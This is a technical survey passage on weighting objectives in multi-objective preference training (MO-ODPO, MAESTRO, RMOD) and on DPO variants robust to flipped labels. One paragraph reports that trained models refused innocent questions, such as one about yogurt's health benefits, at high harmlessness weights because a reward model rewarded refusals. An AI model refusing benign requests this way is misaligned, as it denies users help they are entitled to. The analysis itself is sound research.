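A model that takes objective weights in its prompt learns each trade-off mainly from the training prompts that specify it. Developers must therefore choose how often each set of weights appears. MO-ODPO sets these frequencies before training with one number, the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$. MAESTRO, the method from Lee and colleagues, instead changes them during training so that the weights the model serves worst appear more often.

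### How the Dirichlet parameter spreads the weights

With two objectives, the first weight $w$ has a density proportional to $w^{\alpha-1}(1-w)^{\alpha-1}$, and the second is $1-w$. Small values of $\alpha$ favour the ends and large values favour the middle:

| $\alpha$ | Draws that give one objective over 90% | Draws that give each objective 40–60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 16% |
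| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

The effect of $\alpha$ depends on the number of objectives. At $\alpha = 1$, the share of draws that give one objective over 90% of the weight falls from 20% with two objectives to 3% with three and 0.4% with four.

Gupta and colleagues found that the front could collapse in two ways. On Anthropic-HH, a low $\alpha$ produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. A higher $\alpha$ made it more steerable. On TL;DR, a high $\alpha$ made the responses cluster around a single trade-off, whatever the weights in the prompt. A suitable $\alpha$ avoided both problems without lowering the quality of the front.

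The paper does not explain why the two tasks differ, but one possible reason is how strongly the objectives conflict. On Anthropic-HH, full answers and refusals are the natural extremes, and the model has to learn careful partial answers from prompts that ask for balance. A low $\alpha$ produces few such prompts. On TL;DR, a good summary can do fairly well on both objectives, so the best response may be nearly the same for most weights. Only extreme weights would then need a different response, and a high $\alpha$ produces almost none of them.

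Some results from Lee and colleagues fit this explanation. On Anthropic-HH, their harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked 26% of response pairs the same way, while their humour and helpfulness models agreed on 38%. They trained models by reinforcement learning with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, 1 or 5. The highest value worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness, which conflict more, and worst for humour and helpfulness. On TL;DR, where Gupta and colleagues had the opposite problem from Anthropic-HH, the two reward models agreed on 44% of pairs. But these are only three cases, and the two groups used different reward models.

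With some objectives, no distribution of weights will help much. When Lee and colleagues used a different model to score summary quality on TL;DR, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting. Even models trained separately for each weighting differed only slightly.

A developer could also avoid $\alpha$ by training on a fixed grid. For example, He and colleagues trained MOC on eleven weightings from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If these come up equally often, each extreme gets 9% of the training, compared with 5% for MO-ODPO at $\alpha = 1$ after its weights are rounded. They then tested four random sets of weights outside the grid and found no obvious loss of quality. This is a mild test, since with two objectives every new weight is within 0.05 of one on the grid. A fixed grid also gives easy and hard trade-offs the same amount of training.

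### What a good average can hide

Let $J(w)$ be the model's average weighted reward when its prompt asks for the weights $w$. Methods that draw weights from a fixed distribution aim, at least roughly, for a high average of $J(w)$ over that distribution. Suppose 90% of the draws come from one region of weights and 10% from another:

| | $J$ on the common weights | $J$ on the rare weights | Average | Worst |
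|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Second model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Training for the average selects the first model, although it serves users in the rare region worse. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that if one model is better by $\Delta$ on the common weights and worse by $\Delta$ on the rare ones, its average is higher by $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of rare draws. Here the difference is $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. The average favours the first model as long as the rare region makes up less than half of all draws.

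The choice of $\alpha$ determines which users are rare. At $\alpha = 5$, if the reward for every user who puts over 90% of their weight on one objective fell from 0.7 to 0, the average reward would drop by only about 0.001.

### How MAESTRO chooses its training weights

MAESTRO turns training into a game between the language model and an adversary that controls the Dirichlet distribution:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J(w;\theta)\big].$$

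Here $\alpha$ is a list with one positive number per objective. The ratios between these numbers set the average weights, and their total sets how tightly the draws cluster around those averages. For example, $\alpha = (2, 6)$ gives average weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and $(20, 60)$ gives the same averages with much less spread. In the set $\mathcal{A}$, each number is between 0.001 and 100.

Each round of training has three steps:

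1. Draw eight prompts, with weights from the current Dirichlet distribution, and have the model answer them.
2. Change $\alpha$ so that weights with low payoffs become more likely.
3. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and update the model by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to raise the weighted reward.

If $R_j$ is the payoff of response $j$, $\bar R$ the average payoff in the batch of eight, and $w_{jk}$ the weight that prompt $j$ put on objective $k$, the update in the second step simplifies to

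$$\alpha_k \leftarrow \alpha_k\, e^{-\eta g_k}, \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} (R_j - \bar R)\,\log w_{jk}.$$

Multiplying by an exponential keeps every $\alpha_k$ positive. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1 with two objectives and 0.3 with three.

Suppose half of the batch has weights (0.5, 0.5) and a payoff of 0.4, a quarter has weights (0.9, 0.1), and a quarter has (0.1, 0.9), both with a payoff of 0.6. Then $g_1 = g_2 \approx -0.026$, so both components of $\alpha$ grow by about 0.26% and the next draws are slightly more balanced. A run on the 30,000 prompts of BeaverTails has about 470 rounds. If $\alpha$ grew at this rate in every round, it would rise from (1, 1) to about (3.3, 3.3). The adversary can therefore shift the training considerably over a full run, but it moves slowly and bases each update on only eight responses.

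A simpler adversary would pick the single worst set of weights, as would any adversary free to choose its distribution, because an average is never lower than its lowest member. But the model would then train on one trade-off at a time, and the target would jump whenever a different one became the worst. A Dirichlet distribution with limited concentration always spreads some training over neighbouring weights, although its average is somewhat higher than the true worst case. Lee and colleagues bound the difference at their settings by about $0.14L$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which $J(w)$ changes with the weights.

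### A payoff based on ranks

The payoff $R_j$ is not the weighted reward itself, because an objective with a wide range of scores would then dominate the update. Lee and colleagues first compare each response with the other seven in the batch:

$$R_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,\tilde r_{jk}, \qquad \tilde r_{jk} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i \neq j} \sigma(r_{jk} - r_{ik}),$$

where $r_{jk}$ is the score of response $j$ on objective $k$. The number $\tilde r_{jk}$ is a smoothed version of the share of other responses that $j$ beats. It lies between 0 and 1, so developers need not know the range of each reward model, as they must for MO-ODPO. The language model still trains on the original rewards. Rescaling the rewards by their known ranges gave similar fronts, so the ranks are mostly a convenience.

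They do change what the adversary looks for, however. When the score gaps are small, the payoff is approximately

$$R_j \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{7}\sum_k w_{jk}\,(r_{jk} - \bar r_k),$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the batch average on objective $k$. The adversary therefore favours weights at which the response is hardly better than the average response in the batch, judged by those same weights. These need not be the weights with the lowest reward. The eight responses also answer different prompts, so an easy prompt can make its weights look well served. Lee and colleagues accept that the update is a heuristic motivated by the minimax objective, and rely on experiments to justify it.

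### What the experiments found

The experiments used Llama-2-7B on Anthropic-HH, BeaverTails and TL;DR, and compared MAESTRO with five baselines. These were Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context, Panacea and MORLHF, which trains a separate reinforcement-learning model for each weighting. Each of the last three columns below gives the hypervolume, then the minimum scalarised return (the lowest $J(w)$ among the eleven weightings tested), both averaged over five runs. The training times are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

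| Method | GPU hours | BeaverTails, harmless and helpful | BeaverTails, humorous and helpful | TL;DR, summary and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 101.94 | – | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 / 0.29 | 5.54 / 0.35 | 0.92 / −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 / 0.41 | 6.98 / 0.67 | 1.47 / −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 / 0.02 | 4.55 / −0.05 | 1.32 / −0.24 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 / 0.32 | 4.46 / 0.20 | 0.79 / −0.62 |
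| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 / 0.76 | 8.87 / 1.08 | 1.48 / −0.28 |

On both BeaverTails tasks, MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume and by far the highest minimum return. On summarisation, where the objectives conflict least, its lead in hypervolume was much smaller than the variation between runs, and its minimum return ranked fourth of five, even though the method is designed to protect the worst-served users.

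MAESTRO needs roughly as much computation as one of the eleven MORLHF runs, each of which took about 9.3 hours. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's fronts matched or exceeded those of the eleven separate models. The comparisons with Panacea and Bone Soups call for more caution, because they had to write their own version of Panacea and ran Bone Soups without its extrapolation step, which in the published code was tuned on data overlapping with the training set.

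These methods differ in more than their choice of weights, so the ablation on Anthropic-HH is a better test of the adversary. It keeps the rest of MAESTRO and fixes $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1 or 5. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the full method spanned the same range as $\alpha = 5$, with a modestly better trade-off throughout. For humour and helpfulness, its lead was much larger, and none of the fixed values covered the difficult region. The adversary can also make the two $\alpha$ values unequal, which none of the fixed settings did. A run fixed at the adversary's final $\alpha$ would show whether the benefit comes from adapting during training or just from finding a better distribution. The ablation reports fronts rather than minimum returns, so it is unclear how much of the gain at the worst-served weights is due to the adversary.

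MAESTRO stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues re-scored the existing responses with reward models not used in training. The new scores also revealed that, on Anthropic-HH, every method led models to refuse innocent questions at high harmlessness weights, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness reward model rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. An adversary that chooses only the weights cannot correct this, because its objective is computed from the same faulty scores. BeaverTails was a cleaner test because its prompts are harmful, so a refusal is often right.

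Another test used a model trained on one pair of objectives and changed only the prompt, to ask for the other pair. The model still covered most of a front, with a range four to five times that of the model before reinforcement learning. This suggests that MAESTRO teaches a model something general about following weights in a prompt.

### Whether the lowest return is the right target

The best available weighted sum depends on the trade-off. Among the imaginary models A, B and C in the first table of trade-offs, it is 0.76 at (0.8, 0.2), 0.78 at (0.2, 0.8) and only 0.65 at (0.5, 0.5). Even a perfect steerable model would therefore have its lowest return with users who weight the two objectives equally.

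Let $V^*(w)$ be the highest return that any available model can reach at weights $w$. For each fixed model, the weighted reward is linear in $w$, so $V^*$ is a maximum of linear functions and is therefore convex. With two objectives, this means $V^*$ at equal weights is never above the average of its values at the two extremes, and it is lower whenever the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues observed much higher returns at the extremes than near the centre, and concluded that the adversary concentrates on genuinely conflicting trade-offs. But a lower $V^*$ near the centre would produce the same pattern even if the model already served balanced users as well as possible.

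Regret avoids this problem by measuring the shortfall from what is attainable, $V^*(w) - J(w)$. Suppose a steerable model gives A's responses to users who favour helpfulness and B's to balanced users, but gives users who favour harmlessness something less suitable than C's:

| Weights | Best attainable return | Actual return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
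| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

An adversary that selects the trade-off with the lowest return puts more training on (0.5, 0.5), where the return cannot improve. One that selects the trade-off with the highest regret chooses (0.2, 0.8). The return at (0.2, 0.8) could fall from 0.68 to 0.65 without reducing the minimum across trade-offs, so a model can be optimal by the worst-case standard and still serve some users less well than it could.

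Lee and colleagues prove that if a model's return is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*(w)$ at every weighting, its worst-case return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any single model can achieve. They note that the converse does not hold, so low regret at every weighting is a stronger property than near-optimal worst-case return.

The lowest return also depends on where zero sits on each reward scale. Adding 0.5 to every harmlessness score in the example changes the three returns to 0.86, 0.90 and 1.08. Users who favour helpfulness now count as the worst-served, though no response has changed. Regret stays the same because the addition raises the attainable and actual returns equally. Such a shift doesn't affect MAESTRO's rank-based payoff either, so in this respect its practical adversary is better than the formula it is meant to follow. However, the payoff still compares each response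 with others in the batch rather than with the best attainable one.

Regret is hard to measure because $V^*(w)$ is unknown. Estimating it at eleven weightings takes eleven training runs, which a single steerable model was supposed to avoid. Those runs may also fall short of the optimum, as MORLHF's probably did if a shared model could beat it. The published scores leave out MORLHF, so readers cannot use them to calculate even an approximate regret for MAESTRO. Because $V^*$ is convex, two specialists, one per objective, give an upper limit on it, but this limit can be very loose. With A and C as the specialists, the limit at equal weights is 0.90, while the true value is 0.65.

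Developers can also check for regret with less compute, without training new models. For each set of weights, they can score the model's responses from all the other settings under those weights. If any of these score higher than the response from the requested setting, the difference is a lower bound on the regret. This check can detect a model that responds incorrectly to the weights, but not one that performs poorly at every setting.

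Both measures also depend on whether the KL penalty is included. *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, a 2026 paper on serving many users with a few models, defines the return as the weighted reward minus a penalty of this kind. Lee and colleagues leave the penalty out of the minimum return, so a model can score better by moving further from the reference model.

### What could carry over to online DPO

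An adversary would be easy to add to MO-ODPO because it would only replace the fixed $\alpha$ in the first step. The algorithm already scores two responses per prompt on every objective, so calculating the payoffs would take almost no extra computation. Gupta and colleagues named smarter sampling of the weights as future work.

But the benefit may be smaller than with PPO, which uses the size of the weighted reward. MO-ODPO uses only which response scores higher, so its loss does not directly maximise $J(w)$. If the model serves some weights badly because it never produces a good compromise, drawing those weights more often gives it more pairs of poor responses. The label still picks the better response in each pair, but the difference between the two may have little to do with the compromise that users want.

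There is no direct evidence either way. Lee and colleagues tried fixed $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 in their failed replication of MO-ODPO, so a better distribution of weights probably would not have been enough there. The PPO ablation is therefore the nearest comparison. It agrees with the original MO-ODPO results that harmlessness and helpfulness on Anthropic-HH need plenty of training on balanced weights. This agreement between two quite different algorithms is some reason to expect the choice of weights to matter in online DPO too.

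*MINT* (2026) applies a worst-case criterion to the choice of preference pairs for DPO, ranking candidate responses by their lowest objective score instead of a weighted sum. A response with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 has a higher average than one with 0.55 on both, but MINT ranks the second higher. A response's lowest score is the lowest weighted sum that any weights could give it, so this is a worst case over weights for each response separately. MINT suits a single balanced model because it leaves no weights for the user to set. The paper presents the method as a targeted remedy for neglected objectives and does not claim that it improves results everywhere.

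### Playing the game while the model writes

Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD) also looks for the worst weights, but does so while the model is generating a response. It comes from Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. The language model stays frozen. A separate value function for each objective, $V_k$, predicts the final score of a partly written response. At each step, RMOD considers the game

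$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\; \lambda \sum_k w_k V_k(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution over the next block of text, $V_k(\pi)$ is the expected value on objective $k$, and $\lambda$ controls how far $\pi$ may move from the frozen model. For given weights, the solution has the same form as in the DPO derivation, with each block's probability multiplied by $e^{\lambda \sum_k w_k V_k}$. What remains is a convex problem with one unknown per objective. At its solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has an expected value at least as high.

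Suppose two blocks, P and Q, are equally likely under the frozen model. P has values of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and Q has 0.3 and 0.6. Equal weights favour P. With $\lambda = 5$, the worst-case weights are about 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.71 for harmlessness. P then has a probability of one third, and both objectives have an expected value of 0.47.

In practice, RMOD samples 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each. It starts from equal weights, adjusts them in a limited number of multiplicative steps, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. In the example it would keep Q, so the two objectives are no longer equal within that block. It then recalculates the weights for the next block, which gives it a chance to make up for the lower helpfulness.

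Son and colleagues report that a small $\lambda$ keeps the weights nearly equal and a large one concentrates them on the worst objective. The exact solution can do the reverse, as in the example with $\lambda = 1$, where the distribution cannot move far enough to change which objective is lower, so harmlessness stays the lower of the two and gets all the weight. The reported pattern probably arises because the algorithm's adjustments grow with $\lambda$, so at small values it stops before the weights have moved far from equal.

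The RMOD experiments used Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic-HH, with GPT-4o as the judge. A response won if the lower of its scores on the two objectives was higher than the lower of the frozen model's. The last column gives the time to generate 100 tokens.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| Same decoding with equal weights | 57.6% | 3.14 |
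| Reinforcement learning with equal weights | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8% | 0.32 |

Searching for the worst weights adds under 5% to the time, but generating and scoring 16 candidates makes RMOD about ten times slower than ordinary generation. Its advantage over equal weights is only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance with about 1,000 test prompts. When reward models did the scoring, RMOD's lead over the other methods was larger, up to 20%. The DPO result is hard to interpret because that model's KL divergence from its starting point was only 0.5, so it had evidently changed very little.

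The case for RMOD is stronger with more objectives. Son and colleagues tested five on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests. Decoding with equal weights reduced safety while improving the other objectives, whereas RMOD raised safety with little loss on the others. On ValuePrism, which covers values such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD beat equal weights with up to ten objectives, although both methods did worse as the number grew.

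RMOD is a useful, cautious default when nobody has stated any weights. It cannot serve a user who wants helpfulness weighted at 0.8 and accepts the consequences, because it recalculates the weights whatever the user chose. The fine-tuned version keeps most of the gain and runs at normal speed, but has the same limitation.

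## Noisy preference labels

Choosing the right objective weights cannot make up for wrong labels. DPO is especially sensitive to them because its updates are largest for pairs the model appears to have ranked wrongly. Several groups have changed the loss to limit the damage, each with its own assumption about how wrong labels arise. Most of these assumptions fit badly with labels that come from weighted reward scores, as in MO-ODPO.

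### Flips, close calls and disagreement

Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 74 prefer the first. As with the earlier 60% split, the choice could be close, or people could really disagree. Some of the other 26 labels could also be flips, from people who were tired or misread the question and would choose differently on a second look, and only flips are label noise in the strict sense.

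Most datasets have only one label per pair, which reveals very little about whether that label is flipped. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how accurately flips can be detected at best. If an observer knows the true reward gap $d$ between two responses and considers a flip as likely as a correct label, their best guess about whether the label is flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This is 5% for a gap of 3, 27% for a gap of 1 and 43% for a gap of 0.3. A flip is therefore almost impossible to detect when the two responses have similar rewards, though it can be detectable when the gap is large.

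*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) attributes disagreement to annotators who emphasise different objectives, have different expertise or follow different norms, and warns that treating it all as noise leads to averaging. Multi-objective datasets avoid part of this problem because each label applies to one objective. A cleaning rule that treated conflicts between objectives as mistakes would delete a lot of useful data. Such conflicts made up 50–60% of the pairs selected for labelling by Vu and colleagues' method on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

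Estimates of real flip rates are rough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 5–20% as a rule of thumb for human annotation. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of more than 80% between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, so the two differ on less than a fifth of comparisons. Neither figure separates flips from close calls and differences of opinion. Most noise experiments instead add artificial flips at a known rate.

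A single noise rate can also hide large differences between pairs and between people. Noise is uniform if every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled, and non-uniform if the likelihood depends on the pair. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) considers non-uniform noise the more natural assumption. The likelihood may also depend on the person. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict simulated people's preferences from their profiles, and its accuracy varied from person to person. They then obtained correct labels for 20% of the comparisons, prioritising a chosen group and people whose preferences the model predicted badly. This closed 75–86% of the gap in average predictive performance between training on predicted labels alone and training on correct labels alone.

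### Correcting for a known flip rate

The simplest noise model flips every label independently with the same probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. Label smoothing, known in this setting as conservative DPO or cDPO, mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w).$$

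This keeps the model from becoming certain of any label, but it does not undo the flips. Suppose 90% of correct labels favour the first response and 20% of labels flip. The observed share is then $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$, as in the example above. Plain DPO trains the model towards 74%. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in effect flips another fifth of the labels and trains the model towards 64%, further from the correct 90%.

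Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

When a label flips, the two losses in the numerator swap. Averaged over flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel, and the loss for the correct label has coefficient $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1$. The average therefore equals the loss on clean labels, which is why this loss is called unbiased. In the example, the model's target returns to $(0.74 - 0.2)/0.6 = 90\%$.

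Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ also magnifies the randomness in the labels. For a simplified model whose log-probabilities depend linearly on its parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

| Flip rate | Error bound, relative to clean labels | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
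|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 5 times | 25 times |

The correction requires a value for $\varepsilon$, which developers can tune by cross-validation. Setting it too high is risky. If only 10% of labels had flipped, the observed share would be 82%, and correcting with $\varepsilon=0.2$ would give a target of 103%. A model's probability cannot exceed 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain.

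A network that can memorise individual labels has a similar problem even when $\varepsilon$ is correct. In plain DPO, the gradient weight on a pair falls to zero as the model fits the label. In rDPO it never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which at a 20% flip rate is a third of plain DPO's maximum. The correction works only on average, when the model has to fit many similar pairs together.

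### Letting the model or an adversary adjust the labels

Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, doesn't need a flip rate. Write $\ell$ for the DPO loss on one pair. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big],$$

where $\beta'$ is a new parameter, separate from DPO's $\beta$. Its gradient is the ordinary DPO gradient with each pair weighted in proportion to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$. At the default $\beta'=1$, this weight is proportional to the probability that the model itself gives to the label. In a batch of two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. At $\beta'=0.1$ they are 2.0 and practically zero.

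Wu and colleagues derive this loss from distributionally robust optimisation and describe the re-weighted data as a worst case. But the re-weighting favours the pairs with the lowest loss, which is the opposite of the worst-case training described earlier. This makes sense if high-loss pairs are mislabelled, but as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out, a correctly labelled pair can also have a high loss because it is difficult. When labels are deliberately corrupted, the method can even favour the corrupted ones, because once the model has fitted some of them, the clean pairs that contradict them have a higher loss and get less weight.

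DPO-PRO, the method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, does use a worst case, but only over the label probabilities. Let $q$ be the estimated probability that $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. The adversary may replace it with any $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

This is a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$ around $q$. The worst choice is the end of the interval that contradicts the model:

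$$\hat p = \begin{cases} \max\{0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\} & \text{if the model favours } y_1,\\ \min\{1,\; q + \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\} & \text{if it favours } y_2.\end{cases}$$

Training then uses the DPO loss with $\hat p$ in place of $q$, which adds almost no computation. This loss equals the ordinary DPO loss with $q$ plus a penalty of $|\hat p - q| \cdot |\beta d|$, where $d$ is the log-ratio gap between the two responses. The penalty sets small gaps to exactly zero. For example, with $\rho = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of zero for every pair with $q$ between 35% and 65%.

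The methods disagree considerably about the pair with 74% of labels on one side, assuming it has enough labels to make the share reliable:

| Loss | Preference the model learns | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 64% | 0.59 |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 90% | 2.20 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | Approaches 100% | No finite value |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 60% | 0.41 |

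rDPO is the right method if a fifth of the labels were flipped at random, but plain DPO is better if the split in labels reflects a close call or real disagreement among annotators. In that case, both rDPO and Dr. DPO exaggerate the majority's preference. Smoothing and DPO-PRO make the model more cautious whatever the cause of the split, which can prevent overconfidence but doesn't recover the correct preference.

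Other methods estimate the reliability of each label. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* gives each pair its own flip probability. A pair with a probability of 0.5 has no effect, and a higher probability can make the loss train the model on the reversed label. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each label a reliability weight between 0 and 1. Labels that match the model's ranking keep a weight of 1, and those that strongly conflict with it get a lower weight. A label with a weight below 0.5 counts in reverse.

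### What the flip experiments found

Luo and colleagues also ran one of the most recent tests with flipped labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random, and used three random seeds for each flip rate. A reward model compared the results with those of plain DPO trained on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. Both cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate.

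| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Smoothing did worse than no correction, and rDPO recovered only part of the lost performance. Gradient size may explain some of these differences. At the start of training, when the model has no preference on any pair, all three methods' gradients point in the same direction. With 30% of labels flipped, rDPO's gradient is 2.5 times as large as DPO's, and cDPO's is only 0.4 times as large. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method might narrow the differences in performance.

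Flipped labels hardly hurt PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, but probably not because the methods identified them. PLC-DPO estimates whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses. The share of its correction applied to flipped pairs matched the flip rate, which is no better than chance. RW-DPO targeted flipped pairs more accurately, although at most half the pairs it flagged were flipped. Yet the two methods had nearly the same average win rate, and both beat DPO even without added flips. Both also had slightly lower accuracy on clean preference pairs, so their better win rates don't mean that they recovered the original preferences.

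Dr. DPO was not in this test, but it did well in others with random flips. On Anthropic-HH, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 30% flips, Wu and colleagues reported an accuracy on held-out pairs of 62.7% for Dr. DPO, 60.6% for rDPO and 58.5% for DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with flip rates up to 30%, *CompassDPO* (2026) found that Dr. DPO was second only to the paper's own method, which limits updates that conflict with the model's current preferences. However, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO in the earlier experiment where flips systematically favoured shorter responses.

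Win rates can be a poor guide to noise tolerance. In the Anthropic-HH test, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.8% with 40% of labels flipped, but its win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Worse labels should not improve a model, so small differences in win rate may not be meaningful.

The results for DPO-PRO are mixed. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* tests it on UltraFeedback with a small Phi-3 model, comparing three values of $\rho$ with DPO and Dr. DPO. The win rates below come from a reward model that compared the trained model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset.

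| Method | No flips | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

With 30% of labels flipped, both DPO and Dr. DPO scored higher than DPO-PRO, contrary to the paper's claim that DPO-PRO outperforms the baselines at every noise level on the reward-based metrics. DPO-PRO's clearest lead is at 60%, where most labels are wrong and a method can do well by learning less from them.

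In a second test, language models wrote rules for deciding which members of a maternal health programme should receive calls from health workers. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO won 45.0%. Without flips, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. DPO-PRO's win rate was almost 29 points higher with flipped labels, which is hard to explain, so the evaluation may be unreliable.

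The best results for rDPO come from a test that closely matched its assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's average reward was 0.99, the same as DPO's on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO averaged 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

Using the unbiased loss to train a reward model for reinforcement learning raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94. This result may be the most relevant to MO-ODPO, because human labels affect its language model only through the reward models. A developer could train each reward model with the unbiased loss, using a separate $\varepsilon$ for each objective.

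### Why weighted scores have no single flip rate

In MO-ODPO, a label flips when errors in the reward scores reverse the order of the two weighted sums. Consider the earlier responses A and B, where A leads by 0.3 on helpfulness and B leads by 0.6 on harmlessness. Suppose the measured difference on each objective has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1. (This figure is only an illustration; nobody has measured it for MO-ODPO.) If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, the probability of a flip is

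$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|0.3\,w - 0.6\,(1-w)|}{0.1\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is the true margin between the weighted sums, and the denominator is the standard deviation of its error.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Margin in favour of A | Chance of a flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.0) | 0.30 | 0.1% |
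| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.21 | 1% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.12 | 7% |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.03 | 35% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −0.06 | 20% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.15 | 2% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | −0.24 | 0.04% |

With the same two responses and the same scoring errors, the flip rate ranges from practically zero to 35% depending on the weighting. The average over the eleven weightings is about 6%, but rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.06$ would apply the same correction to a label that is 65% reliable as to one that is 99.9% reliable.

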